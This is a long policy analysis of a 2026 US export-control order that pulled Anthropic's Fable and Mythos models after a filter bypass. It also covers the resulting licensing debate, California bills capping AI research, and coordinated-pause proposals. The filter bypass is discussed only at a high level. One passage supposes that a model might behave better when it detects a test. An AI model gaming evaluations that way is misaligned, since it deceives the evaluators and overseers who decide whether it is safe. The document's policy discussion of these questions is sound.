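The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that they let the department skip the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Other departments don't need to approve them either. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that this letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

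Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), that he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Wilful violations of export law carry criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, whereas no individual at a frontier developer faces prison under California's SB 53.

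Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported hacking abilities give that worry some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to restrict foreigners from every country.

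The order's legality also depends on whether using a model counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. This rule fits a model's weights well, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic's customers send questions to its servers and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

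The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could reply that access leaks the technology itself. A foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is unlikely to persuade a court. The "deemed export" rule does not cover the machine-readable version of a program, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work out the original code from it. Distillation is a similarly indirect way to extract what a model can do.

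Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers are controlled technology because they help people build tools for cyberattacks. That would more easily justify restricting dangerous answers than banning foreigners from using Fable for harmless tasks such as planning a holiday. He considers the legal basis at least plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain".

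A company has few ways to challenge such a letter. It can apply for a licence or appeal to the under secretary, but the order stays in force during an appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it. In this case the under secretary was Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter. Congress has also exempted export controls from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a company that sues needs other grounds, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

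Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little to block. Whether the department had the power to impose them may remain unsettled until the government issues another such order.

### The terms for restoring access

Commerce did not announce in advance what Anthropic had to do to return the models to the market. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the criteria, the timetable and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains their 12 questions.

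In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

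Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report, quotes the letter's account of what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks in the models and address them
- work with the government on standards and releases, including for future models
- report malicious activity to the government

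These terms do not include a test that the models had to pass. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the filters before access returned. But the quoted terms don't include the 99 percent figure, so another developer could not tell whether 95 percent would have been enough.

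Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, assign staff to work with the testers, and set aside computing power for government research. It also promised to notify the government of serious ways around its filters. These promises are more specific than the terms in Lutnick's letter, but Anthropic set out no penalty for breaking them.

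### No finding of a broken promise

Lutnick acted because of a risk of foreign military use. As far as anyone has shown, the withdrawal was not a penalty for breaking a safety commitment. There was no known finding before the order that Anthropic had broken its safety framework, and the government's review framework did not exist yet, so the company could not have violated it. Anthropic had also let the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable's filters before the launch.

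The closest thing to non-compliance was Anthropic's reported refusal to either fix the flaw or withdraw the model when the administration asked. The claim comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, whose public account Rozenshtein summarises. Anthropic's statements of June 12 and June 30 do not mention such a request. Even if Sacks is right, the company had no known legal duty to agree.

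A developer can avoid a fine under California's law by following its own framework, but doing so would not necessarily have prevented this order. The safest response for other developers is therefore to agree to whatever the government asks before a launch, even if the request is unreasonable.

### Security concern or political dispute

Sacks said the flaw made a "cyber weapon" usable. Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. A member of Congress asked him whether his bureau had done the analysis, and he pointed to CAISI. Outsiders can't easily check that work because administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

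Anthropic's tests suggest that the danger was small. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, which tests models for the government, considered both the old and the new filters extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI's assessment conflicts with the supposed reason for the emergency order, which was the filters' weakness.

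But Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion. The government may also have worried more about what others could extract by developing the method than about what Amazon's researchers had already extracted. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow bypass, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

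The political explanation is based on a feud that began before Fable. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was fighting this in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each day proved the Pentagon was right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities.

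Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats this as an answer to whether Anthropic had been singled out. The request weakens the political explanation, since the administration had no comparable feud with OpenAI. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after its launch. If Anthropic had already refused a request, that could explain the difference without any hostility; otherwise, the harsher treatment looks more like retaliation.

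Security concerns seem more likely than hostility to have triggered the order, given Amazon's report and the later request to OpenAI. Hostility may still have made officials quicker to use their strongest tool. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

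### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but instead gave it to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. The company did not think such a process should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

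No export order against OpenAI is known, so the company could probably have launched on schedule without breaking the law. It had also just seen Anthropic forced to withdraw its two newest models in one evening. The episode suggests that one forced withdrawal can make the next developer accept a delay voluntarily. A credible penalty is supposed to have the same effect, but unlike this order, a penalty normally punishes breaking a known rule.

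### The unpublished review framework

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its early August deadline. It would not disclose the framework's contents or which companies had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

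There are good reasons to keep some of it secret, since developers could train their models to pass known tests and a detailed list of feared abilities might help attackers. These reasons don't apply to who makes the decision, when it is due or how a company can contest it. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public won't even learn which companies take part or who the trusted partners are. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but warns that a process built on White House discretion could become permanent without public input.

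### Licensing in practice

Under a licensing system, a developer needs the government's permission to release a model. Adam Conner argues in his Center for American Progress article that the United States now has such a system. In his view, the government sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets early access and when the public may use it. He made the same charge in October in the legal publication Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), his article there, asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

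Conner fears political abuse most. He writes that because the criteria for choosing trusted partners are secret, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. He has no evidence that this has happened. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

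People with quite different politics agree with the label. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June 2 order was bound to create involuntary preapproval, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary, and a clause in the executive order supports this. The clause is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Just Security points out, the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress. Kessler also undercut the official position in July, when he was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway.

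The framework is voluntary in that no known law requires a developer to submit a model, but a developer that declines still risks a letter that could shut off its product the same day. The evidence, mainly two cases in one month and a framework that outsiders have not read, does not quite support calling this a licensing system. A true licensing system would also give developers a decision they could rely on after launch, which they lack now.

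### Speed and its costs

Commerce forced the models off the market three days after the launch. California took about four months to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a European fine would take at least weeks. If Fable had been helping criminals attack hospitals, even a few weeks' delay could have been disastrous.

The department saved time by skipping most of the steps that would have tested its judgement. It published no threshold and sought no formal agreement from other departments, and Anthropic says officials gave the company only verbal evidence. An official could act quickly and still keep some checks by issuing a temporary order first, then publishing reasons and facing a judge within days. Shortly before the order, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous releases, but with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's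 objection on June 12 was to the process and to the claim that a narrow bypass justified a recall.

The halt also took a defensive tool away from people trying to repair software. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and some for longer. On June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for other partners in the United States and abroad, even though Lutnick had dropped the licence requirement.

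### What the order did not stop

The order did not prevent Anthropic from training a more powerful model. American employees could still use Fable and Mythos, and the company trained its new filter during the shutdown. The restriction on foreign staff could have slowed research, since frontier developers recruit worldwide, but Rozenshtein notes that it might also have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Export controls can make training harder, but they cannot directly halt it.

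Export rules may not stop the next release within the United States. This order cut off all users because Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners. A developer that checked every user's nationality could comply by excluding foreigners and continue selling to Americans, including those who would use the model to commit crimes. Export rules also exempt software that its developer has already published widely, so they would probably do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

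## Proposed laws that would slow or stop AI development

Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models in June 2026, the same week the Commerce Department forced the company's two newest models off the market. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November and called for limits on training and on the use of AI in AI research. On December 7, California legislators introduced bills that would impose some of these limits. None of the proposals is law yet, and several omit the numbers that would determine how much they slow AI development.

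### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) wrote its *Advanced AI Framework* mainly for the US government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold matches the EU's. It focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

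Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would have to start hiring an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models and publish a review. Companies might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

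In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposal, the company argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". The framework therefore outlines a way for an agency to block models. The agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer did not complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
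3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found that the models, as released, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or ban the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. Civil penalties would grow with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue, though Anthropic does not specify a percentage. Unlike under the June order, a developer would know in advance what it must do to resume releases.

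Anthropic also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. But if a government laboratory found a danger that both the developer and its evaluator had missed, the agency could not block the model for that reason. The fourth violation also gives developers an incentive to write reassuring risk reports, because admitting a significant risk could lead to a ban.

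Anthropic's framework mostly copies SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, so a developer might not have to report another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which happened a month after the framework came out.

### Amodei's plan of November 2026

By September, Amodei had concluded that better safeguards were not enough and that developers also had to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that risk prevention needed time to catch up with the models' abilities. His November essay turned this into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five principles:

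- Developers assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders test models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to employees'.
- Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
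- Capability thresholds block training or release if safety and security have not improved to match.

The power to stop training is the largest change from the June framework, which deals mainly with releases. This power would apply even to models that a company never released, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. He does not think models can build their successors alone yet, but he believes they could soon. Earlier that month, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is close to the doubling that partly defines the research threshold in Anthropic's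 policy.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which Amodei calls an experiment. During the wait, it can still use the new model for safety and security research. The difference between 14 days and 90 is roughly what one would expect from a collective action problem, since a wait required by law would also delay Anthropic's American rivals.

Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts Amodei's premise that careful management can make the risks very small.

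### AB 1 and evaluators inside companies

AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 as a much stricter law. According to its official summary, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally and before releasing it. They would also have to report incidents, including loss of control of the kind seen in the summer of 2026, within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

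The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill also lowers the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor.

Amodei modelled his version of resident evaluators on bank supervision. Examiners work on site at the largest American banks, where they can read internal records and question staff. An evaluator inside an AI company could notice that engineers had skipped a test, whereas an outside laboratory sees only what the company sends. Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators, so a company could not choose the most agreeable one.

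Banking also shows that supervisors can see a problem and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. AB 1's emergency orders would let officials act on what evaluators find. The effect of those orders would depend largely on how readily the office, which has little experience of AI, would use them against a company that disagreed with its own evaluator.

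### SB 27 and SB 11

State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would restrict AI research directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, which makes their long list of its weaknesses more persuasive.

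The bill would impose two limits starting on April 1, 2027. The first would cap the share of computing power that a developer may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would bar a developer from using a model to automate frontier research until a set period has passed since the last change to the model's weights. During that period, the developer could still train, test and sell the model or use it for safety and security. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the delay blank.

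If a law capped research at 40 percent of a developer's chips, a developer with a million chips that used 600,000 for research would have to move 200,000 to other work. But if it bought another 500,000 chips, it could again use 600,000 for research. A cap on the share therefore slows research much less when the total number of chips is growing.

From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing for safety. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Developers would report monthly on their models' abilities, their use of computing power and how much AI speeds up their staff. These reports would not need independent verification until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap began.

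The attorney general could seek an injunction and fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The bill also leaves that percentage blank. A daily fine tied to revenue could deter a developer far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, but only if the state could detect the violation.

SB 11 is the most severe of the three bills. Mowshowitz describes it as an outright moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the senators' package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium applies without an official first finding a particular model dangerous, so what it stops depends on how the law defines the banned work. If "self-improving" meant that AI trains its successor with no human involved, the ban would stop nothing today, given Amodei's account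 of what models can do. If the term covered any AI help with AI research, the ban would stop much of the industry's daily programming.

A temporary ban also needs an end date or a condition for lifting it. A fixed date is clear but may arrive before anyone has solved the safety problem, while a requirement to prove safety could keep the ban in place indefinitely. The biologists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 avoided some of this difficulty by also calling for a meeting early the next year.

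California's legislature begins its main work on January 4, 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Ordinary bills passed that year would take effect in January 2028. SB 27 would normally need a two-thirds vote in both houses, as an urgent measure, to take effect in April. Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to sign or veto the bill.

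### Federal testing without a power to block

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. A developer that released one without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The department could not block a model because of its results, so a developer that cooperated fully could release one that had failed every test, although Congress would learn more about the danger.

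A law can favour the developer further by letting it proceed if the evaluator misses a deadline. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger notify the government and normally wait 30 days. If the government does nothing, they may merge, and to stop them it has to go to court. Trump's voluntary framework is similar on paper, since it offers the government access to a model for up to 30 days but gives it no formal power to refuse a release.

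The default rule matters most when the agency testing models is short of staff. If it can test four models a month and receives six, a rule that allows release by default lets two reach the public untested, while a rule that requires permission delays two, even if both are harmless. Developers would also have a reason to answer the agency's questions slowly under the first rule and quickly under the second.

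The main proposals answer the questions about triggers and restarts as follows:

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Work it could stop | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | One of four violations | An agency, or a court at its request | Further releases; in extreme cases, use of released models | The developer corrects the violation |
| Amodei's blocking power | A failed test, or abilities that outpace safety | The government or licensed testers | Training and release | Safety and security catch up |
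| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | The law sets the length | Using the model to improve the next one | 60 to 90 days pass |
| AB 1 emergency order | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Whatever work the order covers | The official summary gives no condition |
| SB 27 delay | A change to a frontier model's weights | The law sets the length | Using the model to automate research | The set period passes |
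| SB 27 cap | Applies continuously | The law at first, then also the Office of Emergency Services | Research above the permitted share | The state raises the cap |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The developer skips testing | Department of Energy runs the tests | Release | The developer takes part |

Congress could also prevent the California bills from taking effect. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft could conflict with some of the new proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines another developer's blueprint, which would copy recent state laws into federal law and then override the states. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at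 least as strong as its own framework.

### One model under a 90-day wait

If a developer finished a model called Heron on May 1 and had to wait 90 days before using it for AI research, it could still sell Heron immediately, so a hospital could use it on May 2. Until July 30, the developer's researchers would have to use Heron's predecessor to work on the next model.

Suppose the next model takes 180 days of research with the predecessor's help. The table shows how long it would take if Heron made research twice or ten times as fast.

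| | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron doubles research speed | 90 days | 97 days | 135 days |
| Heron makes research ten times faster | 18 days | 31 days | 99 days |

In the second case, with a 90-day wait, the researchers finish half the work before they can use Heron, which then does the other half in nine days. The wait makes the project take 50 percent longer if Heron is moderately useful, but more than five times as long if Heron is extremely useful. This fits Lifland and colleagues' view that a delay works best once AI has automated most research, while a computing cap slows developers immediately. The calculation leaves out the time needed to run experiments and train the model, which a faster researcher cannot always shorten.

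The developer could evade the rule by using a smaller model, because SB 27's delay applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues think training methods are already improving fast enough for a new model below that threshold to beat the older, larger ones the delay permits. They recommend removing or revising this exemption. The developer could also sell Heron to a start-up that SB 27 does not cover, let the start-up do the research and later buy the results.

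Amodei's version applies only to a significantly more capable model, so a developer could avoid it in a different way, by splitting a large improvement into small updates. If "significantly" meant 10 percent better than the previous version on some set of tests, a developer could issue three updates, each 8 percent better than the last. The third would be 26 percent better than the original, but none would trigger a wait. Comparing each update with the last model that had completed its wait would prevent this.

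The rule can also delay harmless work. Under SB 27, the waiting period starts from the last change to the model's weights. If the developer retrained Heron on July 20 because it sometimes ignored instructions, the wait would last until October 18. A developer in a hurry might postpone the fix. An exception for safety fixes would help, but someone would have to check that a fix did not also make the model better at research.

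### The same model under a blocking rule

If an evaluator found that Heron helps users make a dangerous virus even with its filters on, a rule like the one in Anthropic's framework would let the agency ask a court to ban further releases until the developer fixed the problem. If customers were already using Heron, restricting it would require an extreme case. The evaluator would test Heron again after the developer improved the filters.

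A developer could avoid a ban on releases by using Heron only in-house and selling any discoveries it makes. This is why Amodei would extend the blocking power to training and AB 1 would require a risk assessment before internal use. Heron might also behave better when it detects a test, so even an honest developer and a competent evaluator could approve it by mistake.

Safe models could often be blocked by mistake. Suppose that 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Blocking every flagged model would stop 28 models, 19 of them safe, and let one dangerous model through. Evaluators could reduce wrongful blocks by examining a model more closely when it fails the test, instead of treating the failure as grounds for an immediate ban. This takes time, so someone must decide whether the model stays available in the meantime.

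### Whether an agency would have the authority

A federal agency cannot create a licensing system for AI without a law from Congress. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political importance. In 2024, courts also stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. A statute that vaguely allowed an agency to "ensure AI safety" would therefore be a weak basis for stopping a training run. Congress would have to say explicitly that the agency could stop training runs, and on what grounds.

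In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. Defendants in AI cases would probably cite that ruling to challenge fines imposed by an agency's own judges. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue for every remedy would avoid this problem, but enforcement would be slower.

California can regulate without Congress, but its legislature cannot leave the basic policy choice to an agency. SB 27's computing cap looks fairly secure on this point if lawmakers fill in the number themselves. The power to limit AI progress "in other ways", as Lifland and colleagues describe it, is more open to challenge because an emergency office would decide how fast an industry may advance. Giving the office a clear goal and a list of factors to weigh would make that power easier to defend.

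Companies might also argue that one state cannot set the pace of a national industry. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

### Release bans and free speech

An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that it violates the First Amendment. Whether a ban on releasing a model is a prior restraint depends partly on whether the model counts as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel held that licensing rules for exporting encryption code restrained speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court could decide. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld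 an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

The second approach would help a government that blocked a model because it could break into computers. The government's position would be weaker if it objected to the opinions or information in the model's answers. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to study may have a stronger free-speech claim than one that sells access to a service. Limits on computing power or on the internal use of a model seem easiest to defend, because they don't prevent anyone from publishing.

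If courts did treat release as speech, a licensing law would need strict procedures. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the censor must either approve a film within a short fixed period or go to court and prove that the ban is justified. The court must also decide promptly. Anthropic's framework includes a similar option, a temporary emergency restriction that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. A 90-day review followed by a year of appeals would be much harder to defend.

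Compulsory reports carry a smaller legal risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. SB 27's figures on computing power are facts about a business, so requiring them is probably less likely to be blocked than requiring an opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

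### Hearings before and after a halt

The Constitution's guarantee of due process generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something valuable. In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately close mines that posed an imminent danger. Mine owners could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days.

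An AB 1 emergency order could follow the same pattern. If Heron's agents were breaking into a hospital's computers, officials could order the developer to shut them down that afternoon and hear its objections the next week. Capping the developer's research for three months without a hearing first would be harder to justify, because a slow-moving danger leaves time for one. The June order gave Anthropic almost no notice.

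Due process also requires a law to be clear enough that people can tell what it forbids. SB 27 would ban using a new model's output to "materially improve" frontier training methods. A researcher who asks Heron to explain a statistics paper and has a useful idea a week later might have broken that rule. Lifland and colleagues think the definition is good but somewhat vague, and that it may need to be more specific before the state can enforce it.

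A long moratorium could lead companies to demand compensation for losing the use of their property. They would face an unfavourable precedent in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment to the landowners.

### Who would benefit from a slowdown

Critics suspect that leading developers support regulation because it protects their lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills meaningfully restrict only frontier companies and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

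That answers the charge that the bills would crush small start-ups, but a slowdown could still protect the leading developer from the one in second place. Under a 40 percent cap, a developer with a million chips could use 400,000 for research, while a rival with 500,000 could use only 200,000. The rival could no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its chips to research. A cap on the absolute amount of research computing would narrow the gap, but the largest developers would presumably fight it harder.

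Amodei himself accepts the objection about lost benefits, which strengthens it. He writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He considers stopping AI development undesirable partly for this reason, and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He argues that progress would still seem fast after a slowdown. A waiting period harms patients less than a release ban because they can use the new model from the start, but it postpones whatever the next model would have discovered.

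Weak tests are a more serious problem for the blocking rules than for waiting periods and computing caps, which don't require anyone to measure how dangerous a model is. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and suggests that governments could begin with lighter powers. Waiting periods and caps, however, burden careful and careless developers equally, so they give a company less reason to improve its safeguards.

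The power to stop a model could also be abused. The June order makes it easy to imagine officials using a vague safety law against a company that had offended them. Anthropic's proposal would require an agency to treat equally capable models alike and would give developers a fast route to court. SB 27 would give officials more discretion, and they could keep changing the limits. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He endorses it now because self-improving AI may be less than a year away.

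Lifland and colleagues worry that SB 27 would do too little and take effect too late. One of them expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers by about May 2027, a month after the limits would begin, and the others expect it later that year. They estimate that the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so for safety research and broader agreements. If those dates are right, a court order suspending the law for six months could remove most of its benefit.

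## Plans for companies and countries to halt together

A law in one state cannot stop a developer in another country, and a developer that stops alone may fall behind. Several groups have therefore proposed that all frontier developers, or the governments that regulate them, agree to halt together, but none of these plans is in force.

### The 2023 open letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated March 22, 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include every key developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

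The Future of Life Institute's open letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The organisers said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that they did not want to stop all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

No major developer paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that his company was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter came out.

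The letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, or how a lab could know before training whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4. Its only condition for restarting was that at least six months had passed, so labs could have resumed in September without any new safety rules. Few signatories ran a frontier lab, whereas the biologists who called for the 1974 halt included pioneers of the technique.

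### Coordinated pausing

Six months later, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper from GovAI, proposed a halt that would start only when a test revealed a danger. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Their plan has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities.
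2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, along with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. The developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold.

For example, if one company's model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its rivals would stop training similar models and restrict access to those they had already released. They would also stop publishing research that could help others build such a model. Participants could not publish the weights of frontier models, since they would then be unable to restrict access to them.

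Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail, or how similar another model must be to the failed one for its developer to pause too. They suggest making the tests for restarting harder and more varied than the tests that triggered the pause. Otherwise a model that narrowly failed could pass after a minor adjustment.

A developer loses less by reporting a danger under a joint pause, because its rivals stop too and it avoids the worst result in the payoff table. But the rivals may want to restart sooner, since their own models did not fail. A leading developer might also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and a lagging one might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent testing and whistleblower protection to make such abuse harder.

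They describe four versions of the plan:

| Version | Why developers would pause | Who checks | Who decides when to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
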